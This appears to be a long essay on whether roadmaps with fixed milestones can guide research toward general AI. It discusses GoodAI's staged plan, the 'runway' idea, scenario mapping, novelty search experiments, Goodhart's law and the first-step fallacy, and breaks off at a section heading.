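The plan has five stages, numbered 0 to 4. Stage 0 comes before anyone has written any code. At stage 1 the system has learned nothing, but programmers have built in a few general abilities, including the ability to acquire skills gradually. At stage 2 a teacher corrects it while it learns simple general skills and a simple language. By stage 3 it can take instructions and feedback in language, learn specialised skills and explore on its own. Stage 4 is human-level AI, which goes on improving itself.

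The skills are partially ordered, so some must come before others while the rest can come in any order. AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* reports a stricter version, in which each skill depends on all the preceding ones. Either way, a team may not skip ahead. GoodAI counts chess as an open problem because the programs that play it well did not build that ability on simpler skills.

This rule makes the work harder to share. An outside group that takes on a problem from the middle of the roadmap has to build on the skills that come before it, and GoodAI concedes that it might have to give the group its current AI system. The company also admits that gradual learning can hide better solutions, as when a child who has learned to walk always walks and may never discover a way to fly.

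GoodAI planned to teach these skills in a "School for AI", a simulated visual world with simplified physics. GoodAI's staff would watch how well the system learned, then revise both the lessons and the system. Rosa and Feyereisl suspected that the text-only world of the 2015 roadmap would make it harder to judge which tasks are easy, because a learner that can see can progress naturally from simple patterns to complex ones.

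The company also set up the AI Roadmap Institute, which was meant to collect roadmaps from different groups, translate them into common terms and compare them. GoodAI's *Events* page dates the institute's founding to 8 December 2016. The last event listed there, less than six months later, was about how to stop a race to build AGI from crowding out safety. In September 2018 GoodAI published another roadmap, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, but it shows three hypothetical futures and does not compare research plans.

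GoodAI later replaced its list of skills. Its *Roadmap* page describes a plan for 2021 and 2022 with four research areas, including learning to learn and lifelong learning. By February 2024 the company was adding long-term memory to agents that ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had trained without going through GoodAI's stages. In 2025 GoodAI was working on a game with AI characters and on swarms of autonomous drones. It still names general AI as its long-term goal and wants agents that build up skills gradually. Companies can change direction for commercial reasons, so the change is only weak evidence that the original order was wrong.

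The table compares the two plans with the 2015 roadmap on the four claims.

| Claim | Mikolov and colleagues | Adams and colleagues | *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Not claimed | No, many routes | Yes, for the most general skills |
| Order | Yes, between levels | No | Yes, in part |
| Sufficiency | Yes, with a hedge | Only for the employment test, which is the goal itself | The aim, but many skills still missing |
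| Dates | None | None | None |

Because Adams and colleagues claim so little, later events could hardly prove them wrong, but their chart is also little help to a funder deciding what to pay for first.

### When money can buy progress

Levin and Maas explain why a useful roadmap might be possible at one time and not at another. They use the term "surface area" for how easily a problem divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. If the surface area is small, progress depends on a few theorists having the right ideas, often in sequence, and hiring more researchers does little to speed it up.

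As the theory improves, the surface area grows. The field reaches what they call the "runway" when a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build AGI within several years. They put that scale at about 0.4% of a country's GDP in the peak year, or roughly $80 billion a year for the United States in 2020.

Their contrast between a bomb project in 1932 and one in 1942 supports this well. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium atoms could split until December 1938, so physicists had this idea in 1942 but not in 1932. A roadmap from 1932 could not have included uranium enrichment, because nobody had a reason to enrich uranium. The planners would have had to fill the gap with the physics they knew, and a bigger budget would have paid for more of that physics.

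It is easy to pick the two dates with hindsight, however. A government in the 1930s would have needed some way to tell whether it was on the runway, and Levin and Maas suggest six signs to look for in AI:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how performance grows with data, computing power and training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
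- There are several possible ways around each obstacle.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories and governments, which may know more than the public does, act as if AGI is within reach.

Levin and Maas admit that these signs are rough. The one about sub-problems is nearly circular, because a field that shows it almost has a roadmap already. Insiders can also be wrong. By Levin and Maas's account, DARPA, the US military's research agency, wrongly believed it was on the runway when it ran its Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993. They reply that even if nine out of ten such attempts are premature, the possibility of the tenth is worth taking seriously.

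In 2020 they thought the behaviour of laboratories and governments was evidence against a runway. No AI laboratory had secured several billion dollars a year in funding, although the largest technology companies could have afforded it, and hardly any leading researchers claimed to have a full engineering plan. AI companies have since spent far more, so funding is now evidence for a runway.

Levin and Maas also considered whether the necessary theory already existed, so that a language model like OpenAI's GPT-3 needed only more weights, data and computing power. They thought it more likely that the runway was still to come. If the theory did already exist, the roadmap to AGI would be very short and consist mostly of making the model bigger, with no obvious need to teach it in stages.

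On this account, a plan that divides the work is most useful late in the research, once the basic theory exists. Researchers would most like guidance early on, but planners are least able to give it then.

### Mapping many paths

Gruetzemacher and Paradice accept that nobody knows how to reach AGI, but they still want a roadmap. They argue that ordinary technology roadmapping isn't rigorous enough and suits AGI badly because it normally produces a single path, while AGI probably has many. They propose scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in 2005 for planning under great uncertainty. Traditional scenario planning works with two to eight possible futures, while List's method typically joins 30 to 50 smaller scenarios into a network of causes and effects.

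The network consists of event trees. To make one, participants write a technology on a large sticky note and put it in the middle of a sheet of paper. They write what would lead to it on smaller notes to the left, and what might follow from it on notes to the right. If the technology were long-term memory, for example, a note on the left might name a way to decide what to forget, and one on the right might name an assistant that learns a job over several months. A facilitator then helps the group connect related trees with ribbon. If a note is too vague, participants can break it into parts and make trees for those.

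Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted the method for AGI as a series of four half-day workshops, ideally with 15 to 20 experts. In the first, the experts map the technologies and recent milestones that led to current AI. In the second, they set out several visions of how AGI might arrive, then split into two groups, one working forward from present technologies and the other backward from the visions. In the third, they connect the results, vote with coloured stickers on which parts matter most, and look for gaps between the paths. In the last, they finish the map of technologies and add milestones to it.

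Choosing the milestones last is a sensible change. In 2009 the participants submitted their scenarios before the workshop began, so the group placed ready-made milestones on a chart. In the new method, participants must first say which technologies could lead to which, then decide how to tell whether each one has been achieved.

A map of this kind can show the plans of rival groups side by side without anyone having to claim that a particular milestone is necessary. But it can contain only what the participants think of. They then vote out unpopular items, which might include the one that turns out to matter. If physicists had tried this method in 1932, they would have produced more paths than a conventional roadmap has, but none would have included nuclear fission.

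The method has had little testing on AGI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report one trial workshop with early-career researchers, most of whom found it very valuable. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the map they produced was good. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted that little public work of this kind existed and invited others to try variations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommended scenario planning as a complement to numerical forecasts, especially for thinking about sudden breaks from a trend.

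In their survey, Gruetzemacher and Paradice see little downside to a new mapping effort, since at worst the field would gain an updated map and learn nothing from it. This is fair for the workshops, which take only two days. The larger risk is that funders might later use the map to allocate money and turn down projects that are not on it.

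## The argument that prescribed milestones mislead research

A funder who rejects projects because they are missing from a roadmap may reject the one that would have led to the goal. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, AI researchers who worked on programs that imitate evolution, think this is the normal result of pursuing an ambitious goal directly. In *Questioning Objectives*, the first chapter of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that great discoveries often depend on earlier results that seem unrelated to them. They call a result that makes a later one reachable a stepping stone.

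Their argument runs as follows:

1. An ambitious goal is more than one stepping stone away, so nobody can reach it directly from what exists now.
2. The stepping stones seldom resemble the goal.
3. People who pursue a goal judge each new result by how near it seems to the goal, and they can usually judge nearness only by resemblance.
4. They therefore give low marks to many of the results they need, and high marks to some that lead nowhere.

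Stanley and Lehman conclude that steering by an ambitious goal makes it less likely that anyone will reach it.

### Vacuum tubes and flatworms

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is supported by historical examples. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a collection of long extracts from the book, gives the example of the vacuum tube, a device that controls an electric current. Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. As kingcnut points out in *Review Essay*, ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, later depended on more than 18,000 of them. Yet someone who wanted to build a computer in 1900 had no obvious reason to work on radio receivers. Evolution is another example. People descend from flatworms, whose great innovation was a body with matching left and right sides, and no test of intelligence would have shown that flatworms were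 promising.

Stanley and Lehman then propose a general hypothesis that people almost never invented the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind. Their own example of the aeroplane only partly supports this. Nobody invented the engine for flying, but the Wright brothers set out to build a flying machine and looked for an engine because they needed one. The goal of flight could not have produced the engine, but it was a good guide once engines existed. Stanley and Lehman also draw their examples from past successes, without counting the stepping stones that people did plan or the undirected work that led nowhere.

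Stanley and Lehman accept that setting and following a modest goal makes good sense if it is only one stepping stone away. kingcnut explains the moon landings, an obvious counterexample, in the same way. NASA could break much of the problem down into engineering tasks, but nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. Levin and Maas draw much the same distinction between the atomic bomb in 1932 and in 1942.

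The concession is incomplete because the book offers no way to count the remaining stepping stones in advance. Stanley and Lehman also write that any problem without misleading signals is trivial. So whenever a planned project succeeds, a defender of the theory can say that its goal was modest all along. The general argument cannot establish how misleading the signals are in a particular field, which is the useful question.

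### Deception in a small maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the more technical version of this argument in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score ends in a local optimum, a dead end far from the goal.

Suppose a searcher has to cross a room divided into squares, numbered by column and row, with row 0 along the bottom edge. The searcher starts at column 0, row 0, and the exit is at column 4, row 0, so the straight-line distance is 4. A wall between columns 2 and 3 blocks the way in rows 0 and 1 but not in row 2. The searcher can move one square up, down, left or right, but only if the move shortens the straight-line distance to the exit.

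The first two moves reduce the distance from 4 to 3 and then to 2, where the wall blocks the way. Moving up would increase the distance to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and moving back would increase it to 3, so the searcher refuses both and stays there forever. The exit is only six moves away: up twice, right, down twice, and right again. On that route the distance rises to 2.24 and 2.83 before falling to 2.24, 1.41, 1 and finally 0.

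A more patient searcher could tolerate two bad moves. But if the wall blocked the first ten rows, the route around it would pass through a square about 10.2 units from the exit, more than twice as far away as the start. Any supervisor who checked the distance at that point would cancel the project.

Milestones can make this better or worse. If the planner sets the milestone "get halfway", the searcher reaches it in two moves at column 2, row 0, which is exactly half the original distance from the exit but is also the dead end. If the planner instead sets the milestone at column 3, row 2, just past the gap, the searcher reaches it and then the exit by following the same strict rule. A staged plan can therefore remove the deception completely, but only if the planner already knows the layout of the maze.

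Lehman and Stanley discuss this remedy because researchers who evolve programs sometimes give them a series of carefully chosen targets. They argue that for ambitious goals, the right series may be difficult or impossible to work out beforehand. Choosing the targets also requires the researcher to know the problem intimately, which defeats much of the purpose of having a machine learn. This part of their case applies most directly to the 2015 roadmap. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a series of targets without knowing in advance which steps would lead to an intelligent machine, rather than ranking Learners by how much they resemble a finished one.

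The objection counts mainly against the claim about order. It also weakens the claim that the milestones are necessary, because planners who cannot recognise stepping stones in advance have no grounds for saying that every route passes through the ones they chose. But Lehman and Stanley say only that the right series of stepping stones "may" be impossible to find, and they don't prove that this is true for AI.

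They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, in which David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is best across all possible problems. The theorem rules out both a general solution to deception and any guarantee that searching without a target will do better, so the choice of method depends on the problem.

### AI research as a search for algorithms

Stanley and Lehman (2015) apply the argument to their own field in *Case Study 2*, the book's chapter on AI. They treat AI research as a search through possible algorithms and ask what guides it. By kingcnut's account, they find two rules of thumb: an algorithm deserves further work if it beats existing ones on a benchmark, or if somebody can prove that it has desirable properties.

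Journal editors and conference organisers enforce both rules. In O'Reilly's *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine learning algorithms*, Stanley argues that interesting work which satisfies neither rule goes unpublished, so nobody can build on it. A new kind of algorithm will often lose to one that thousands of people have spent years improving, and that result is little indication of where each could lead. Requiring proofs also restricts the search, because researchers who keep only algorithms that satisfy the assumptions behind existing theorems rule out every path that breaks those assumptions.

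As a remedy, the chapter proposes a form of peer review in which reviewers must ignore a paper's results and judge its central idea, according to Matuschak's notes on the book. Stanley and Lehman think experts can recognise junk without a rule to help them. Some no doubt can, but reviewers who ignore results will find it harder to reject an attractive idea that doesn't work.

None of this is specific to roadmaps, and a roadmap could even help here. A benchmark for adult-level conversation would give no credit to a strange new learning machine that can only repeat characters. The 2015 roadmap would, because its lessons start with repeating characters. But the roadmap helps a new machine only if it happens to be good at the early lessons. A method that is bad at repeating characters but would be excellent at reading is worse off under the roadmap than under no plan.

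### Wandering, and what counts as interesting

Stanley and Lehman argue that a search without an objective need not wander aimlessly. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a program for behaving unlike anything it has done before. A simulated robot, for example, soon runs out of new ways to crash into a wall, and can then earn rewards only by learning to steer. They argue that the world prevents endless trivial variation, and that simple behaviours give way to complex ones. Their evidence comes mainly from simulated mazes and from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures.

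But the objection that novelty search wanders is a strong one when there is a particular thing to find. As kingcnut observes, novelty search would struggle to reach any given spot in an infinite maze. Stanley and Lehman admit that their method fails on sufficiently complicated mazes too, though they found that its performance declines more slowly than that of a search for the exit as mazes get more complicated.

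They reject the compromise of keeping the goal while being open-minded about the route, arguing that a misleading measure of progress misleads even an open-minded searcher. The small maze above suggests that they reject it too quickly. Six of the eight moves on the successful route shorten the distance to the exit, and only two lengthen it. A searcher who used the distance most of the time and explored when stuck would do well. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty* reports that a mixture of this kind beat either method alone in mazes without outer walls.

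The history of AI is also a reason for caution about doing without targets. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), AI researchers and their patrons relied on free exploration from the 1950s to the late 1980s, and the field lost much of its funding when this approach failed. The US government then pushed researchers towards benchmarks, which helped lead to modern neural networks. However, the early researchers often had grand goals of their own, so this period was not a clean test of what Stanley and Lehman recommend.

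For human researchers, Stanley and Lehman replace novelty with interestingness and advise following whatever seems likely to open up new possibilities. Critics can answer that this brings the goal back indirectly, because someone who hopes to build AGI will, for that reason, find a new kind of memory more interesting than a new way to compress photographs. In *Art In The Sciences Of The Artificial*, Stanley (2018) openly defends subjective judgement and thinks AI researchers have more to gain than to lose by allowing some of it into scientific discussion.

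Hidden goals do less harm than the critics suppose, because different people have different ones. Stanley and Lehman accept that individuals will pursue their own objectives, as long as the whole system doesn't share a single one. They want researchers to work separately and build on each other's results, and they want funders to spend some of their money on proposals that sharply divide experts. On this reading, a team can follow a roadmap privately without doing much damage, as long as funders don't all adopt the same one. The first version of the 2015 roadmap, presented as one vision among many, would therefore be less likely to do damage than the common framework that Adams and colleagues wanted.

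Researchers who search this way give up control over where they end up. Stanley and Lehman promise remarkable discoveries but cannot say which. Their approach may suit a society that funds thousands of projects, but it is a poor fit for a funder who wants AGI in particular. In Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, Stanley concedes that an algorithm with unpredictable results is harder to sell commercially.

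### The odds on a six-stage plan

The case against fixing a long plan can be made from probability alone, without a theory of what stepping stones look like. Suppose a roadmap has six stages, and each has a probability of 0.8 of being right, meaning that work on it leads towards the goal. The probability that all six are right is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Planners who are fairly confident of every stage should therefore still expect the plan to be wrong somewhere. For an even chance of getting all six right, they would need a probability of about 0.89 for each stage, and for a 90% chance, about 0.98.

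This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that the others are. Real stages are probably linked, since the same people chose them using the same theory of intelligence. If that theory is either right about every stage or wrong about every stage, the probability that the whole plan is right is 0.8. If the errors overlap as little as possible, it could be zero, because six 0.2 chances of error add up to more than 1 and can cover every possible case. The figure of 0.26 lies between these limits, and the probability of 0.8 for each stage is only an illustration.

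A plan with a mistake in it still has some value. On average, 4.8 of the six stages are right. If errors are independent, a team working in order will complete about three good stages on average before it meets the first bad one. If the bad stage is merely unnecessary, the team loses some time, but if it leads to a dead end, it may stop the team altogether.

The odds improve a great deal if the team reviews each stage after finishing it and replaces a wrong one with a new choice that again has a 0.8 probability of being right.

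| What the team does | Chance for each stage | Chance for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the original plan | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Notices half of its wrong stages and replaces each once | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Notices every wrong stage and replaces each once | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Notices every wrong stage and replaces it as often as necessary | 1 | 1 |

In the last case the team needs 1.25 attempts per stage on average, so it does the work of seven and a half stages instead of six. With revision, a team that would probably have failed can finish by doing 25% more work.

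A team can also gain by putting off its choices, because stage six is harder to choose at the outset than stage one. If the probabilities of choosing each of six stages correctly are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that the whole plan is right is only 0.14. If the team instead chooses each stage when it reaches it, and by then has a 0.95 probability of being right, the chance rises to 0.74. This resembles what Stanley and Lehman allow, since the team chooses only the next stepping stone each time.

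So a revisable plan avoids much of the objection, but this depends on the team noticing its mistakes. In the table, a team that notices none of them is back at 0.26, however willing it is to revise. Mistakes are hard to notice because teams usually judge a stage by whether the system passed its test. In the maze, the searcher passed the halfway test in the fewest possible moves, even though the milestone was wrong. The planner could have discovered the error only when everything tried afterwards failed, and a research team in that position can easily blame its engineering or its budget instead.

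The arithmetic is a reason to doubt any plan whose milestones are presented in advance as both sufficient and correctly ordered. It doesn't show that a particular milestone is unnecessary.

### Goodhart's law

A separate argument concerns the tests. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

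*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of goal-directed machines, takes over four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal go together only imperfectly. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets very tall players, some of whom can't play.
- Extremal: the two go together over the usual range and come apart beyond it, so the trouble appears only when people push the measure very high.
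- Causal: the two go together although neither produces the other. Children with large vocabularies tend to read well, but giving a machine a longer word list need not help it to understand a story.
- Adversarial: people game the measure. In a story that kingcnut calls perhaps apocryphal, the British in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Selecting the top scorers can mislead funders even when the measure is very good on the whole. Imagine that 1,000 systems take a milestone's test. For 990 of them, the score equals their true ability, spread evenly from 0 to 70. The other ten have memorised the answers, so they score 95 with an ability of 20. The overall correlation between score and ability is about 0.93, yet a funder who backs the top 1% by score gets only the ten memorisers.

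*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) formalises the problem by treating a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. It examines how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the highest-scoring options as the selected share shrinks towards zero. Under reasonable assumptions about the goal and the discrepancy, the correlation can fall close to zero, which the paper calls weak Goodhart, or become negative, which it calls strong Goodhart. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The severity depends on how the goal and the discrepancy vary. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that very large discrepancies matter most, and the word "benign" in their title reflects the fact that a measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. Goodhart's law often applies, but not always, and a planner can try to find out whether it does.

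Goodhart's law and deception are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. Stanley and Lehman themselves support their case with Campbell's law about social indicators, a close relative of Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, a team passes the test without acquiring the skill. With deception, the team acquires the skill that the milestone calls for, but the skill doesn't bring it closer to the goal. In the maze, the searcher got stuck even though the distance to the exit was exact at every step and nobody cheated. Fresh or secret test questions can help with Goodhart's law but not with deception.

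Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to doubt that the milestones are sufficient, since a team may reach all of them with a system that has few of the abilities they stood for. The 2015 roadmap's rule of counting new tasks makes cheating harder. But the count is also a measure, and once a prize or a budget depends on it, people will look for tasks that count as new but can be learned with old tricks.

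### The first-step fallacy

Even an honest pass on a well-made test may be weak evidence of how much work remains. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) explains the "fallacy of the first step", a mistake named by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and pioneer of machine translation. Getting from not doing a thing to doing it badly is usually much easier than getting from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see a computer do something badly for the first time tend to assume that only patience is needed for it to do it well.

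Bar-Hillel (1962), writing about his own field in *The Future of Machine Translation*, recalls that by 1952 little more than a mechanical Russian–English dictionary was enough to give an expert reader the sense of most scientific texts. Funding and research groups followed. Ten years later, machine output was still so rough that, by one estimate, it took about four times as long to read as a human translation. Machines could not use background knowledge to settle ambiguities, as a physicist usually can when deciding whether the protons in "slow neutrons and protons" are slow too.

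In 1967 Bar-Hillel gave the example of a chess program that plays its first six or seven moves well but may not be able to play the rest of the game. He later tested this on a program at MIT that supposedly played like a talented amateur. It played by the book, answering within a second or so, until Bar-Hillel's tenth move, which no expert would recommend. The program then took about a minute and a half to reply and blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

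A chess program that has stored standard openings and one that understands chess will both play the first nine moves well, so those moves are weak evidence of which program is which. The same reasoning applies to milestones. Suppose an approach to AGI has an even chance of being a good one. If good approaches pass the first milestone 95% of the time and dead ends pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51%. If good approaches pass it 60% of the time and dead ends 10%, a pass raises it to 86%. Early success is therefore evidence for an approach, but it is weaker the more often dead ends also succeed. Easy first milestones make a roadmap practical, but dead ends often pass them too, so they are weak tests of whether the roadmap leads to AGI.

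The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) takes the point much further in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, comparing AI researchers to a man who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky if he keeps going. He writes that early success is no basis for predicting final success, and that there is no reason to think AI is making progress or is even possible. The second claim does not follow from the first. Seymour Papert of MIT had already objected that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how a machine would do something as a reason to believe that no machine could, in a 1968 essay reproduced in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

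The later history of machine translation supports Papert. Bar-Hillel called fully automatic translation "wholly utopian" and dismissed the use of learning machines for it as premature at best, but learning machines eventually achieved it. He was right, though, that the field needed a radical change of approach to get out of its impasse. The mechanical dictionary was a success but a poor guide to what would work.

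In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) updates the argument to cover neural networks. The first fallacy she describes is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that every advance on a particular task brings general AI closer. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its question-answering system Watson, which were praised as first steps, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which was described as a step towards general intelligence. GPT-3 now looks like a poor example, because OpenAI developed far more general models from it, while Deep Blue and Watson had no comparable successors. But all three announcements relied on the same kind of inference, and in 2021 people could not have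 told from the announcements alone which one would prove right.

Mitchell also points out that tasks that are hard for people, such as playing Go or translating between hundreds of languages, have often been easier for machines than things people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement. A roadmap that follows the order in which children learn can therefore put the hardest stage first. She warns too that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", which leads to headlines that computers read better than people. If milestones had modest technical names, fewer people would think that a machine that reaches one has the skill it was meant to test.

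The first-step fallacy is a reason to doubt that reaching every milestone would be enough for AGI, and especially that the share of milestones reached measures how much work remains. Mitchell's point about which tasks are hard for machines counts against the order of the milestones.

### AGI as a guiding goal

Everything so far takes AGI for granted as the destination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the destination, and name six traps that they believe talk of AGI makes worse:

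- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes it easy to present an exploratory finding as the confirmation of a theory, or a piece of engineering as a scientific result.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical, although it depends on what people value.
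- Goal lottery: luck, money or fashion decides which goals the field pursues, whatever their merits.
- Generality debt: because the tool is supposed to do everything, its makers put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- Normalized exclusion: experts from other disciplines, and the communities that will live with the results, have little say in the goals, while the few companies with enough computing power have a great deal.

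The goal lottery comes closest to Stanley and Lehman's worry. As an example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades in which most of the field neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. This is good evidence that a whole field can settle on the wrong approach, but weaker evidence against AGI as a goal, because the companies that bought expert systems wanted tools for particular trades. The paper argues that AGI aggravates problems AI research already had, but does not measure by how much.

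Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for specific goals, and a staged plan fits that call fairly well because it replaces a vague ambition with tasks that a machine either can or cannot do. But if everyone has to follow the plan, it conflicts with their call for many paths. They also want a wider circle of people to choose the goals and a broad public discussion of what AI is for. Stanley and Lehman, by contrast, distrust consensus and would prefer to let researchers follow their own hunches.

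Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that defenders of AGI could be right that the field only needs a better definition. They doubt that one would help much, because the words "intelligence" and "general" invite hype however researchers define them. The definition also tends to change. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, as they did with the Turing test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a shared goal is sometimes essential, as in the response to climate change. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a worthier aim than AGI but at least as hard to define.

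Their objection leaves no standard for judging whether a milestone is necessary or sufficient for AGI, but it does not challenge the predicted order or dates of particular skills. It weakens a roadmap less if the milestones are worth reaching for their own sake. A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be useful even if nobody ever agreed on what AGI means, whereas a program that can find an apple in a text-based world is useful only if it leads to something else.

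## Experiments on searching with and without a target

Stanley and Lehman's distrust of ambitious targets grew out of experiments on small computer programs.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm: it keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies some of them with random changes, and repeats this many times. Usually such a program copies the candidates that come closest to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, changed only the rule for choosing which ones to copy. In their main experiment the candidates were neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze, and the program worked like this:

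1. Run each robot and write down a short description of its behaviour. In the maze, this was just the point where the robot ended up.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population, and with an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Find the robot's nearest neighbours, 15 of them in the maze, and average its distances to them. This average is its novelty score.
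4. Add the robot to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
5. Copy the robots with the highest scores, make random changes, and start again.

Lehman and Stanley squared the distances. A robot whose neighbours all stopped 2 units away therefore scores 4, and one whose neighbours all stopped 10 units away scores 100, even if it stopped in the corner furthest from the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can stop when one has.

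The networks begin very small and gain units and connections as they evolve, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. Novelty search therefore proceeds from simple to complex, like a roadmap, but without anyone choosing the steps.

### Robots in mazes

The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a goal-directed search, which scored each robot by how close it finished to the exit, and with a search that picked parents at random. Both main mazes had dead ends close to the exit. In the hard one, a robot had to go a long way in the wrong direction before it could reach the exit.

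| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 solved | 40 solved | 21 solved |
| Hard | 40 | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 solved | 2 solved | – |

On the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. On the hard maze, picking parents by their distance to the exit worked no better than picking them at random.

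They found a smaller advantage for novelty search with a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 simulated seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. A robot that has just begun to swing its legs usually falls over, so a search for distance discards it, while novelty search keeps it if it falls in a new way.

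*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) also found that novelty search did well on these mazes, with 49 successful runs on the medium one and 48 on the hard one. Novelty search succeeded in 39 runs on a harder maze and 24 on the hardest.

The experimenter still has to decide what counts as different, and that decision uses some knowledge of the problem. The robot's final position is a good description in a maze because the exit is a position. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the exit alone, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots on opposite sides of the exit as the same.

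These experiments did not include a staged plan either. The goal-directed robots had a single target throughout, whereas under a roadmap they would have been rewarded for reaching each checkpoint along the way. So the results are only weak evidence against milestones chosen by someone who understands the route.

### Breeding pictures

The Picbreeder website ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set of random variations on them. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the position of a point and returned its colour. Secretan, Beato and colleagues emphasise in *Picbreeder* that visitors could publish their pictures and continue breeding other people's.

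Most possible pictures of this kind are meaningless blobs, but visitors found butterflies, cars, dolphins and a well-known skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors who arrived wanting a particular picture often found the site frustrating.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these pictures again. They kept Picbreeder's software but replaced the visitors with a program that scored each picture by its resemblance to the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and lasted up to 30,000 generations. They did 20 runs for each target.

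| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

A failed run examined about 4.5 million pictures, whereas the skull's original line of descent had involved only about 1,100. For the two simplest pictures, even the successful runs produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals.

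Woolley and Stanley tested whether the measure of resemblance was causing the failures. They gave the program the right network structure for the simplest picture and let it adjust only the strengths of the connections, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a stricter measure would have made things worse for the harder pictures. The eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, so a program that was better at recognising eyes would be more certain to reject those ancestors.

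But the comparison is uneven, because Picbreeder's visitors never had to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley chose it as a target only after it had appeared. Producing it again on purpose is a harder task, just as it is very hard to deal the same thirteen cards twice. Woolley and Stanley reply that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing recognisable pictures, whichever ones they were. This is fair, since a random hand of cards is seldom interesting, but it is less helpful to somebody who wants a particular result, such as a skull or AGI.

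Searching without a target was not enough to reproduce Picbreeder's variety. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with AI models that can interpret images (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). At first the models published pictures quickly and ended their sessions, so the researchers made them continue for 20 generations. The human collection was still more diverse and evocative. In one human line of descent, a face led to an eye, then a frog and then a car, while the models reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Part of Picbreeder's success therefore seems to have come from what people found interesting.

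### Two networks that draw the same skull

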